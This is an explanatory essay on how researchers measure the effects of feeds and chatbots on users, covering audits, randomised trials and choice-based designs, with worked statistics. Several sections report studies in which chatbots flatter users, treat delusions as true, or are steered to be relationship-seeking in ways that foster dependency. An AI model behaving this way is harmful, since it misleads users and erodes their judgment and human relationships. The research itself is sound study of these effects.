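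The researchers reply that real histories make their bots more lifelike than scripted accounts, and that the gap did not grow or shrink over the 60 videos. They also cite earlier panel studies in which viewing of radical content on YouTube didn't increase over time on average and was closely related to what people viewed on other sites. These studies are evidence against a strong, steady pull on the typical viewer. We learn less from them about people who changed before the records began, since a taste acquired on YouTube can also lead someone to other sites. Telling the two viewers in the table apart would require records from before they joined, or an experiment that varies what human viewers see.

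### Simulated users of chatbots

Auditing a chatbot is harder because the user writes half of the conversation. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had the language model Kimi K2 play users with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. In the ordinary chat interface, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, as ChatGPT-5 did.

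The results were less stable than that comparison suggests. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, the programming interface that most audits use, as in the chat interface. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model twice, two months apart, its behaviour reversed. Researchers studying its users could have mistaken this for a change in the users.

*AI Psychosis* (2026) comes closer to replaying a real history. It built simulated users from real people's Reddit posts and had them talk to GPT-5 and two other models, to see whether the users' language became more delusional. But it had no record of those people's conversations with chatbots, so a language model invented their messages, and the real people might instead have argued, changed the subject or closed the app.

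In *PRISM-X* (2026), more sycophancy from the chatbot predicted more from human users, and vice versa. Simulated users were already highly sycophantic in their first reply, and when they became more so, the chatbot became less so. This suggests that an audit relying on simulated users would have got the direction of the feedback wrong.

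## Randomising what people are exposed to

An experiment with human users can show whether a feed changes what people want, which an audit with bots cannot. Researchers randomly assign people to groups that see different content, then compare the groups afterwards.

Take the video service from the first example, with 800 casual viewers who score 2 for liking political videos and 200 enthusiasts who score 8. When users chose for themselves whether to visit the politics section, most of its visitors were enthusiasts. Suppose the service instead picks 500 users at random to see extra political clips and leaves the other 500 with their usual feed. Each group should contain about 100 enthusiasts and average about 3.2. Chance will still leave a small gap, whose typical size is:

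σ × √(2/n)

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary between people, and n is the number of people in each group. For this service the result is 2.4 × √(2/500), or 0.15 points, so the starting gap would be below about 0.3 points in 95% of such draws.

Random assignment balances traits that nobody measured in the same way, such as a recent divorce or a new baby. At the end of the experiment:

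difference between groups = effect of exposure + gap that would have existed anyway

The second part is zero on average, so a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the exposure.

This reasoning applies only to the comparison between groups. A group's own change over time does not measure the effect, even if the group was chosen at random. If the group with extra clips goes from 3.2 to 4.2 over an election year and the other group goes from 3.2 to 3.9, the clips had an effect of 0.3 points, not 1.0.

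Random assignment also doesn't make the participants typical of all users. If the clips add 2 points among the 10% of users who would volunteer for a study and nothing among the rest, the experiment will correctly find an effect of 2 points among volunteers, but the average effect across all users would be 0.2 points.

### Experiments with feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results, which were published in 2023. The change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Companion studies of like-minded sources and reshared posts also found no detectable effect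 on attitudes. Most participants had presumably used the algorithmic feed for a long time, so the experiment tested the effect of removing it, which may differ from its initial effect on them.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube that used real videos and recommendations. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from sets of four recommendations. The researchers randomised whether three of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video, or only two.

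Compared with balanced recommendations, slanted ones raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. People picking at random would have shifted by about 12 points, so the differences are not evidence that viewers' tastes changed. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, most effects on attitudes were indistinguishable from zero. The only exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage studies, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right.

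The studies could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so they are good evidence against a large immediate effect. But the difference in exposure was small, since a shift of 6 to 12 points across four choices amounts to between a quarter and a half of one video. When the researchers varied which side the opening video took, some estimated effects on moderates were two or three times the smallest effect they could reliably detect for slanted recommendations. The videos could apparently persuade people, but the slanted recommendations made little difference to how many persuasive videos they saw.

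The fourth experiment gave people no choice and showed them a sequence that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. Liu and colleagues report no substantial polarisation overall. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, which is short for a claim about radicalisation but much longer than the median exposure of 101 seconds in the experiments they reviewed.

A more targeted change did affect attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to rearrange X feeds in the summer of 2024. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The extension left feeds unaltered for three days, then for a week moved these posts down some participants'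 feeds and added more of them to others'. Each change had its own control group with an unaltered feed, and 1,256 people completed the study.

The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Each estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from almost zero to more than 4 degrees. A fluke is less likely because two separate groups moved in the predicted directions.

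Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American partisan hostility. This conveys how large the effects were but could make them seem lasting, since they didn't measure whether the effects persisted beyond the next day. The size of the effects is also hard to generalise, because cutting exposure to the flagged posts by 91% and raising it by only 23% had about equally large effects.

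All participants were Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer, agreed to install the extension and had feeds with at least 5% political content. In a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert said the study took place in the most heated phase of the election, which may have made people more sensitive to such posts.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm in 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. They paid people to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so they could test switching the algorithm both on and off.

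| Final survey | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| No positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The shift seems to have been mainly among Republicans and independents. Switching the algorithm off had no clear effect on these opinions.

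Three times as many people took part in the comparison, so a small sample can't explain that null result. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the index should have fallen by about 0.12. The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a reversal of that size.

After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm gave much the same answers as those who had used it all along. This would make sense if the algorithm shifts opinions fairly quickly and the shift then persists. But users of the chronological feed had actively chosen it rather than being randomly assigned to it, and on average they were older, more educated and used X more often. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both the choice of feed and the response to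 a new one.

The researchers' main explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, while those who switched it off kept following the accounts they already had.

Gauthier and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of following by looking at what each person would see in chronological order, which doesn't depend on the algorithm's current ranking. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm ended up with 60% more posts by conservative accounts in that feed than those assigned to stay on it. This is strong evidence that the algorithm can change exposure even after someone turns it off, although the data come from the minority who let the researchers record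 their feeds.

The experiment provides weaker evidence that following new accounts explains the change in opinions. Participants were randomly assigned to use the algorithm, but they chose which accounts to follow. Some may have followed conservative activists because their opinions had already changed, and a changed opinion can persist without reminders. A direct test would switch the algorithm off for everyone and, for a randomly chosen half of them, also remove the accounts they had followed while using it.

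Neither switch clearly affected party identification or hostility between the parties. The University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues are more malleable than political identities, which may take much longer to change. That is plausible, but a seven-week experiment can't distinguish a slow effect from none.

### Experiments with chatbots

Chatbot trials often question people after every session, so their results include both differences between groups and trends over time that all groups share. Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about the differences between groups.

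In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that used summaries of earlier conversations, one that used a questionnaire the person had completed in advance, or one that had no personal information. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed every session and passed at least one attention check.

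In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot over time, found it more useful and reported more intimate conversations. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, with no clear difference between groups. The researchers attribute these trends mainly to repeated exposure. Turnover can't be the reason, because the same people completed all five sessions. But every group talked to a chatbot every day, so there was no comparison group with less exposure. The topic also changed each day, and later topics may have invited more personal conversation. People may also have become more comfortable with the study itself. Randomly giving some people one session and others five, with the same topic on the last day, would be a better test of repeated exposure.

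The shared trend and the effect of personalisation can be in opposite directions. Across all participants, agreement that it is acceptable to seek advice from chatbots rose by 0.17 points, but the group whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations ended 0.22 points below the group without personalisation. If the groups were of equal size and started at the same level, these figures imply that agreement in the memory group rose by about 0.07 points. A study of that group alone would have suggested that a chatbot with a memory makes people slightly more accepting, when it made them less accepting than the ordinary chatbot did.

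Even a difference between groups may not be caused by the feature the experiment is named after. After the first session, when the chatbot had no earlier conversations to remember, people in the memory group were less willing to take its advice than people without personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the different instructions given to the memory group's chatbot could be responsible. Random assignment can reveal the combined effect of everything that differs between the groups' chatbots, but not which difference mattered.

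#### Flattery and advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). Some participants held twelve conversations about personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. Others had no assigned conversations.

People generally preferred advice from close friends and family to advice from their chatbot, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted. This is evidence that sycophancy affected whom people wanted to consult, which is closer to a preference than a click or a rating is.

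According to the abstract, participants became nearly as likely to seek advice from the sycophantic chatbot as from people close to them. The trial is better evidence for a difference between the chatbot versions than for a change over time. Participants answered questions about AI chatbots in general in the initial survey but about the particular chatbot they were using in the weekly ones, so the weekly answers have no matching baseline.

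Participants given the sycophantic version also reported less satisfaction with their social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for those given the neutral version. Flattery may have lowered satisfaction, or conversations with the neutral chatbot may have raised it. The group without a chatbot provides little evidence about the weekly pattern, because it completed surveys only at the start and end. Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups in time spent with other people.

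#### Liking a chatbot and wanting more of it

The longest of these chatbot trials separates how much people enjoy a chatbot from how much they want to keep using one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity, to make Llama-3.1-70B warmer and more personal or colder and more formal. They randomly assigned each person to one of five levels of steering.

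In the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell and ratings of the cold versions rose. People were randomly assigned to the versions, so a general loss of interest in the study can't explain why the gap narrowed.

Wanting did not fade as enjoyment did. Averaged over the month, people with the warm versions reported 6 points more sadness when each week's conversations ended. At the end of the study, their interest in seeking AI companionship in the future was 5.8 points higher, after adjusting for initial interest. A one-off preference test would therefore have overstated how much people would go on enjoying the warm versions and missed a lasting effect on what they wanted. Kirk and colleagues measured people's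 stated intentions to seek AI companionship, not whether they later did so.

Sadness also rose in every group, by an average of 1.9 points a week, mostly in the final week. This shared rise is hard to interpret because the question asked whether people felt sad that their conversations were finished "this week", and in the last week the conversations were finished for good. The rise was somewhat steeper with warmer versions, which is better evidence of an effect.

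Kirk and colleagues also classified individuals by whether their liking and wanting went up or down. They describe the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. That percentage means little by itself, because a quarter of people would fall into each of the four categories if both trends were independent random noise around zero. The difference between groups is more informative. For every 23 people assigned to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern.

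A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session. A warm chatbot had no clear effect on their interest in AI companionship a month later, though it did affect the interest of people who used it daily. Kirk and colleagues note that people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other. People in the daily study also answered just after their last conversation, while the others had gone weeks without one. Some of the difference in results may therefore reflect how recently people had talked to the chatbot rather than how often.

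### Comparing positive and null results

The experiments differ so much that counting the positive and null results would be misleading.

| What differed between groups | People | Length | Clear difference | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slant of video recommendations | 8,883 in four studies | 23 minutes on average | Videos chosen | Most policy attitudes |
| Hostile posts on X | 1,256 | 7 days | Warmth towards the other party | Likes, reposts and time on X |
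| X's algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Opinions on issues, accounts followed | Party identification and polarisation |
| X's algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None of the main outcomes | Opinions on issues, accounts followed |
| Personalised chatbot | 992 | 5 days | Acceptance of advice from chatbots | Closeness to the chatbot |
| Sycophantic chatbot | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Preferred source of advice, social satisfaction | Time with others, intellectual humility |
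| Relationship-seeking chatbot | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Enjoyment, interest in AI companionship | Emotional and social health |

A null result carries more weight when the study could have detected a modest effect. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the smallest effect that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level is about:

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

The smallest effect a trial can reliably detect is 0.40 with 100 people per group and 0.13 with 1,000. The sycophancy trial had roughly 340 per group, which gives 0.21. Its two main positive effects were 0.19 and 0.20, just below that size, so its power to detect them was limited. When power is limited, estimates that reach significance tend to be too large, because chance has often pushed them over the threshold. The trial's null results are also imprecise. The estimated effect on how well people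 felt other humans understood them was −0.08, but the data are compatible with anything from about −0.23 to 0.07.

The personalisation trial has the same problem. Personalisation may have had no effect on closeness, but the published figures don't rule out that the questionnaire-based version raised it by up to about 0.3 points, as much as the shared trend did in two days.

How the groups' exposure differs matters as much as how many people are in them. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out, while hiding hostile posts changes something closely related to the outcome. A stronger treatment also doesn't always have a stronger effect. Kirk and colleagues found that moderately warm chatbots produced the most attachment and the greatest interest in future companionship, while the warmest version was less appealing. A trial that compared only the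 warmest chatbot with an ordinary one could have underestimated the effect of a milder one.

Some outcomes change more easily than others. What people watch can change as soon as the options do, and opinions about a current event may change within weeks, but party identification has usually formed over years. Feeds could therefore change opinions on issues without changing political identity. However, Piccardi and colleagues found a change in hostility between parties within a week, so a strong, narrowly aimed treatment can sometimes change a settled attitude.

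### What randomising individuals misses

These experiments change the exposure of a few thousand people at most while the world around them stays the same. When a company changes its system for everyone, users also encounter friends, creators and public debates that the change has affected.

Suppose a feed directly raises someone's liking for political videos by d points. Suppose also that friends' enthusiasm is contagious, and would raise it by a further s points if all of that person's friends had the feed. In an experiment where half of everyone's friends have it:

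- people with the feed change by d + s/2
- people without it change by s/2
- the difference between the groups is d
- giving the feed to everyone would change people by d + s

If d is 1 and s is 2, the experiment measures an effect of 1, although the effect of the whole system is 3. Random assignment has worked perfectly, but the control group no longer shows what people would be like without the feed.

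The same can happen with chatbots. If many people began taking their problems to a chatbot, even friends who had never used one would receive fewer requests for advice. The sycophancy trial measured how participants felt about their relationships, but it could not show how the other people in those relationships were affected.

Creators also respond to changes across a whole platform. Hiding hostile posts from a few hundred people gives the posts' authors no reason to write differently. If X hid those posts from everyone, some authors might become milder or leave, and the effect on readers could be larger than in the experiment. Others might learn to express the same hostility in ways the language model didn't flag, which would make the effect smaller.

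The recommender can also spread the effect from the treatment group to the control group. If it learns from everyone's clicks and the treatment group starts watching more of a topic, it may begin recommending that topic to the control group. The difference between the groups then shrinks, even though the effect is reaching more people.

Researchers can capture some of these effects by randomising whole schools, towns or groups of friends. This needs far more participants, because people in the same group tend to resemble each other. The required sample grows by a factor of:

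1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. With 100 people per town and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is about 6, so 6,000 people provide roughly as much information as 1,000 assigned individually. Even assigning whole towns can't confine the effects of creators with a national audience to one town.

Slow effects are even harder to detect. An effect that grew by 0.01 standard deviations a month would reach less than 0.02 in a seven-week trial, which none of these studies could detect. If it kept growing at that rate for five years, it would reach 0.6. But effects can also fade, as warm chatbots' advantage in engagement did within a month, so multiplying a short-term result by the number of years is no better than assuming nothing further happens. A platform could measure long-term effects by giving a random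 1% of its new users a chronological feed from the day they join and keeping them on it for years. This would also measure the effect of first exposure, which experiments on long-standing users can miss.

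## Recording people's choice before assigning their exposure

Ordinary randomised trials expose people to things that many of them would not have chosen. If the exposure affects those people differently from the people who would choose it, the average effect describes neither group. Viewing records cover only people who chose the exposure, and can't isolate its effect on them.

Leeper (2017), in *How Does Treatment Self-Selection Affect Inferences About Political Communication?*, found that random assignment can hide differences in effect between people who would choose different messages. Researchers can avoid this by recording what people say they would choose, then assigning their exposure at random regardless of their answer. They can then measure the effect separately for people who wanted the exposure and people who didn't.

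### Separating the effect from selection

Suppose people say whether they would rather discuss a problem with an AI or with a human, and a researcher then randomly assigns each person to one or the other. This produces four groups. In the table, Y is a group's average on some outcome, such as how much they enjoyed the conversation, with the choice written first and the assignment second.

| | Received AI | Received human |
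|---|---|---|
| Chose AI | Y(AI, AI) | Y(AI, human) |
| Chose human | Y(human, AI) | Y(human, human) |

Outside an experiment most people get what they choose, so an observer mainly sees the top-left and bottom-right groups. The difference between those two is:

Y(AI, AI) − Y(human, human) = [Y(AI, AI) − Y(AI, human)] + [Y(AI, human) − Y(human, human)]

The first bracket compares people who made the same choice but received different partners. Because partners were assigned randomly, this difference is the effect of talking to an AI instead of a human, among people who chose AI. The second compares people who had the same kind of partner but made different choices, so it measures selection. Comparing chatbot users with people who confide in humans gives the sum of the two.

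Comparing groups along a row of the table isolates the effect, and down a column, selection. The total can also be split by going through the bottom-left group, people who chose a human but received AI. That split adds the effect among people who chose a human to the selection gap among people who received AI. The two splits agree only if the effect is the same in both rows. An ordinary trial averages the two row effects, weighted by how many people would have made each choice.

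### Attack ads and partisan news

According to Srinivasan (2025), in *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, this kind of design dates from a 1989 paper on medical trials by Rücker. Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection*, brought it to political communication with a study of attack ads. They didn't need to ask everyone for a choice. They randomly assigned people to see the advertising, not to see it, or to decide for themselves. If a share p of the people who decide choose to see it, then:

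- effect on choosers = (average of the group that decided − average of the group without ads) / p
- effect on non-choosers = (average of the group with ads − average of the group that decided) / (1 − p)

The first formula works because people who would decline the ads don't see them in either group, so they contribute equally to both averages. Any difference must come from the choosers, who make up a share p of each group. The second formula follows from the same reasoning, applied to non-choosers.

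A software package, *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, includes the original data. Republicans gave Barack Obama an average warmth rating of 22.4 when assigned to see the ads and 28.0 when assigned to see none, a difference of −5.6. Among those who chose for themselves, the averages were 24.8 and 24.6, which on their own would suggest that the ads had no effect. The formulas give an effect of −9.5 on choosers and −3.4 on non-choosers, but the standard errors are 13.1 and 7.1, so neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. Only 35% of those given the choice chose the ads. Dividing by such a small share magnifies chance differences, so the design needs many participants.

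The formulas also assume that an ad has the same effect whether a person chose it or a researcher assigned it, and they work only with two options. If people can choose conservative news, liberal news or entertainment, the deciding group can't show how entertainment fans would respond to either kind of news. In *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019) therefore ask everyone to state a preference at the start. They then randomly assign some people to an option and let the rest choose, which shows how well stated preferences match real choices.

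*Persuading the Enemy* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues, 2019) used this design with 7,298 Americans. Each person read a Fox News article opposing marijuana legalisation, an MSNBC article supporting it, or a Food Network article about grocery shopping. Ten questions then measured their opinions on legalisation on a scale from 0 (most favourable) to 1 (most opposed).

Among people who could choose freely, those who preferred and read Fox scored 0.16 higher than those who preferred and read MSNBC. But when the researchers assigned the articles, reading Fox instead of MSNBC raised the score by only 0.035 among people who preferred Fox. The effect among people who preferred MSNBC was 0.018, too small to distinguish from zero. The articles account for roughly 0.02 to 0.035 of the 0.16 gap, and selection accounts for the other 80–90%. The share attributed to selection may include the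 effects of years of watching Fox or MSNBC, because the experiment measured only the effect of a single article.

The largest effect, 0.04, was among people who preferred entertainment. An ordinary trial would give this effect full weight, even though these people would seldom choose to read either article.

The weak point is the stated preference, because 16–19% of people given a free choice picked something other than what they had said earlier in the same survey. This matters more if the switching isn't random, and an experiment with television clips by Knox and colleagues suggests it isn't. Among people who chose political news from their own side, those who had said they would choose it rated the clip 0.67 out of 1, compared with 0.60 for those who had said they would choose entertainment.

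De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues calculated that the true effect for the entertainment group could be zero if the average opinions of people who state a preference for entertainment and people who act on it differed by 0.02. After allowing for sampling error, a difference of 0.01 would be enough. The direction of the effect is therefore less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

### Choosing between a chatbot and a stranger

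Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to chatbots in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. In two experiments, participants described a recent emotional experience and said whether they would prefer to talk about it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a partner, told them whether it was an AI or a human, and had them exchange text messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and it received the same instructions to be supportive as the human listeners. The main analysis covers 944 people, of whom 65% had chosen AI.

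People who chose AI and people who chose a human had different expectations before anyone started talking. In these experiments and a preliminary survey of 229 people, those who chose AI expected a human to be 1.9 points more judgmental than an AI on a seven-point scale, but about equally supportive. Those who chose a human expected the human to be 2.2 points more supportive than an AI and no more judgmental.

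People who had chosen AI also responded differently to the conversation than people who had chosen a human. Among those who had chosen AI, people who received it reported 1.1 points more enjoyment and 1.2 points more satisfaction than people who received a human. Among those who had chosen a human, enjoyment, perceived empathy and desire to continue did not clearly differ, but satisfaction was 0.5 points higher with AI.

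The average advantage of AI therefore depends on who is counted. For satisfaction, it is about 1.0 point in this sample, but it would be 0.7 if only a quarter had chosen AI and 1.15 if 90% had. A chatbot's ratings could rise solely because the mix of people using it changed.

It is less clear why the groups responded differently. A language model rated the AI's messages as equally empathic whether or not the person had wanted an AI, so the AI's behaviour is an unlikely reason. But people who got the partner they didn't want may have been disappointed. Let e be the benefit of talking to an AI and d the cost of getting the wrong partner:

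- people who chose AI: gap between AI and human = e + d = 1.22
- people who chose a human: gap between AI and human = e − d = 0.52

These equations hold if e is 0.87 and d is 0.35. The satisfaction ratings would therefore be the same if both groups benefited equally from AI and everyone disliked being refused. Asking people for their preference well before the conversation, with unrelated questions in between, might make the assignment feel less like a refusal.

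### What people chose next

After the conversation, participants said whom they would like to talk to the next time they had a significant emotional experience. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% picked an AI companion over a human stranger, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The published counts and regression results imply approximately these figures for the four groups:

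| Share picking AI next time | Talked to AI | Talked to a human | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had chosen AI | 89% | 66% | 23 points |
| Had chosen a human | 30% | 11% | 19 points |
| Selection | 59 points | 55 points | |

Comparing only the people who got what they had chosen would show a gap of 78 points, between 89% and 11%. Of this, 23 points are the effect of the conversation on people who had chosen AI, and the other 55 are selection, a difference that existed before any conversation. The effect of the conversation is still substantial in both rows. Shi and colleagues registered this prediction before running the experiment with Claude, which makes a chance finding less likely.

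The effect is the difference between talking to an AI and talking to a human, so it doesn't show that talking to an AI made people more likely to choose AI. The share choosing AI rose from 67.7% before the conversation to 70.1% afterwards among people who talked to an AI, and fell from 62.2% to 45.5% among those who talked to a human. Nearly all the net change was a shift towards choosing humans among people who had just talked to one.

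The researchers conclude that interacting with AI increased willingness to choose it again. This measure supports that conclusion well only in comparison with talking to a human. The wording also changed between the two questions, from "another participant" to "a human stranger". If the new wording made humans less appealing, it may explain part of even the small rise after talking to an AI. If being asked again made people less willing to choose AI, the AI conversations may have prevented a fall. A third group that answered both questions without a conversation in between would show whether willingness to choose AI rises or falls anyway.

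### Timing, strangers and missing participants

Participants chose again within minutes, so the result may reflect an impression that would fade by the next day. Some may also have answered strategically, asking for the opposite of what they wanted because they had just received the opposite of what they asked for. Shi and colleagues acknowledge both problems and ran a separate month-long trial partly to address them.

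The human alternative was always a stranger, but most people with a problem could also turn to a friend, a relative or a therapist. The alternative affects the share who choose AI, and Srinivasan shows that changing it can also reverse the conclusions of a choice experiment, because it changes who counts as a chooser.

Suppose a third of people are keen on AI, a third are lukewarm and a third are averse, and a conversation with an AI changes some outcome by 1, 4 and 2 points respectively. If the alternative is talking to a stranger, the keen and the lukewarm choose AI, and the average effect is 2.5 among those who choose AI and 2 among those who don't. If the alternative is talking to a close friend, only the keen choose AI, and the averages become 1 and 3, even if the effect on each person stays the same.

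Srinivasan proposes asking people for the smallest payment they would accept to take part, using a procedure that rewards honest answers. This measures each person's willingness without reference to an alternative. In a test with 812 people, an ad for gun control had no clear average effect on how highly they ranked gun laws among five issues. Among the most willing third, it raised the ranking by 0.33 places, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.66. This is weak evidence about the ad, but the method could help in studies of chatbots, where the realistic alternatives vary between people. However, people who ask for too much money never enter the experiment, so the method can't measure effects on them.

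Missing participants are a more serious concern. Shi and colleagues excluded people whose partner dropped out, who reported technical problems, or whose conversation contained fewer than three messages from either side. These rules removed about 11% of the people assigned to an AI and 23% of those assigned to a human, counting the listeners. In the experiment with Claude, people who had chosen AI made up 67% of those remaining in the AI group but only 56% of those remaining in the human group. Chance alone would produce an imbalance that large about 2% of the time, so people who wanted an AI may have been more likely to give up when they got a human.

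The imbalance inflates the headline difference of 24.6 points, which would have been about 21 if both groups had contained the same mix of choosers. Comparing within each row of the table removes this imbalance, but the people who wanted an AI and stayed to talk to a human may still have been unusually open to humans. If the exclusions removed 23% of this group, and all of those people would have picked AI again, counting them would raise the group's figure from 66% to 74% and shrink the effect from 23 points to 15. The researchers report that including everyone who had a conversation made no substantial difference, but this check can't include people who left before their conversation started.

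The assignment was not entirely random either. When the system couldn't find a human partner within three minutes, it switched the person to an AI. These people didn't yet know which partner they were due to get, so the switch can't have disappointed them, but they had waited longer and probably joined at quieter times. In the experiment with GPT-4o, the researchers also assigned one batch entirely to humans to correct an imbalance, and a software setting then assigned another entirely to the AI. They corrected for this by recruiting extra people and discarding some at random. These departures from random assignment could produce an effect of around 20 points only if they were closely tied to people's preferences, which seems unlikely.

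Even if exposure clearly changes people's choices, it may not have changed what they value, because they may just have learned what each partner is like. After talking to an AI, participants rated its emotional support 1.1 points higher than they had expected. Those who had originally chosen a human now rated it as highly as those who had chosen an AI had expected to rate it. People who chose a human and got one rated the support they received 0.7 points lower than they had expected.

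Before the conversation, participants rated how important support, lack of judgment, confidentiality and good advice were in choosing a partner, but they weren't asked again afterwards. A second rating would have shown whether those priorities had changed along with their beliefs.

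## Dropout and unequal use inside experiments

Random assignment makes groups comparable only at the moment of assignment. After that, people quit, researchers exclude some of those who remain, and the treatment can change how much people use the product. Any of these can bring selection back. The five-minute chat experiments by Shi and colleagues had some of this trouble, and the month-long trial in the same paper had much more.

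### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

In that trial, run with OpenAI, participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or an open choice of topic, and separately to text or one of two voices. At the start and end, participants marked whether they would choose a chatbot, a human or both for talking about personal issues.

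Among everyone analysed, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The changes depended on the topic:

| | Personal | Open-ended | Non-personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose AI, day 1 | 31.6% | 24.9% | 20.2% |
| Chose AI, day 28 | 43.2% | 34.4% | 19.0% |
| Change | +11.6 points | +9.5 points | −1.2 points |
| Chose a human, day 1 | 82.6% | 80.5% | 83.1% |
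| Chose a human, day 28 | 72.3% | 75.1% | 81.6% |

The trial can show the effect of discussing one kind of topic with ChatGPT instead of another, provided the groups were still comparable at the end. Because every group used ChatGPT, there is no comparison for how preferences would have changed in a month without it.

That is doubtful, because most participants are missing from the table. Of 2,539 people who enrolled, 1,911 completed the first survey, 1,394 completed the four weeks and only 981 entered the analysis. The most common reasons for exclusion were missing too many daily tasks (644 people) and lacking a first or last survey (535). The researchers also removed 101 people for using the chatbot too little and 29 for typing when they had a voice version, a rule that could only exclude people from the voice groups.

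Shi and colleagues registered their exclusion rules in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing rules that improve the result. Such rules can still remove different kinds of people from different groups.

### Unequal starting points

The table shows a warning sign on day 1, when people in the personal group were already 11.4 points more likely to choose AI than people in the non-personal group. The published percentages are consistent with groups of about 310 (personal), 334 (open-ended) and 337 (non-personal), which gives this gap a standard error of about 3.4 points. Even allowing for comparisons among three groups, chance would produce starting differences this large only about 4 times in 1,000.

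Selective dropout is one possible explanation. Someone who dislikes confiding in software may give up on a month of personal prompts, while someone who wants to confide in it may lose interest in a month of non-personal ones. Suppose the 1,911 people who completed the first survey were split evenly between the topics, and 25.4% of each group chose AI. To arrive at the published figures, the groups would have had to keep these shares of their members:

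| | Personal | Non-personal |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who chose AI on day 1 | 61% | 42% |
| Of those who did not | 45% | 57% |
| Of everyone | 49% | 53% |

Dropout would have to be strongly related to preference to produce the large differences in the first two rows. But the bottom row would look harmless in a report that gave only total dropout.

The timing of the first survey might also matter. Shi and colleagues date it to day 1, and Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who first reported on this trial, say the researchers configured accounts in advance for each condition. If people already knew their topic when they answered, the personal group may have been thinking about conversations they expected to have, and their starting answers would then be partly a result of the treatment. This is only a possibility, because setting up an account in advance doesn't mean its user knew the topic.

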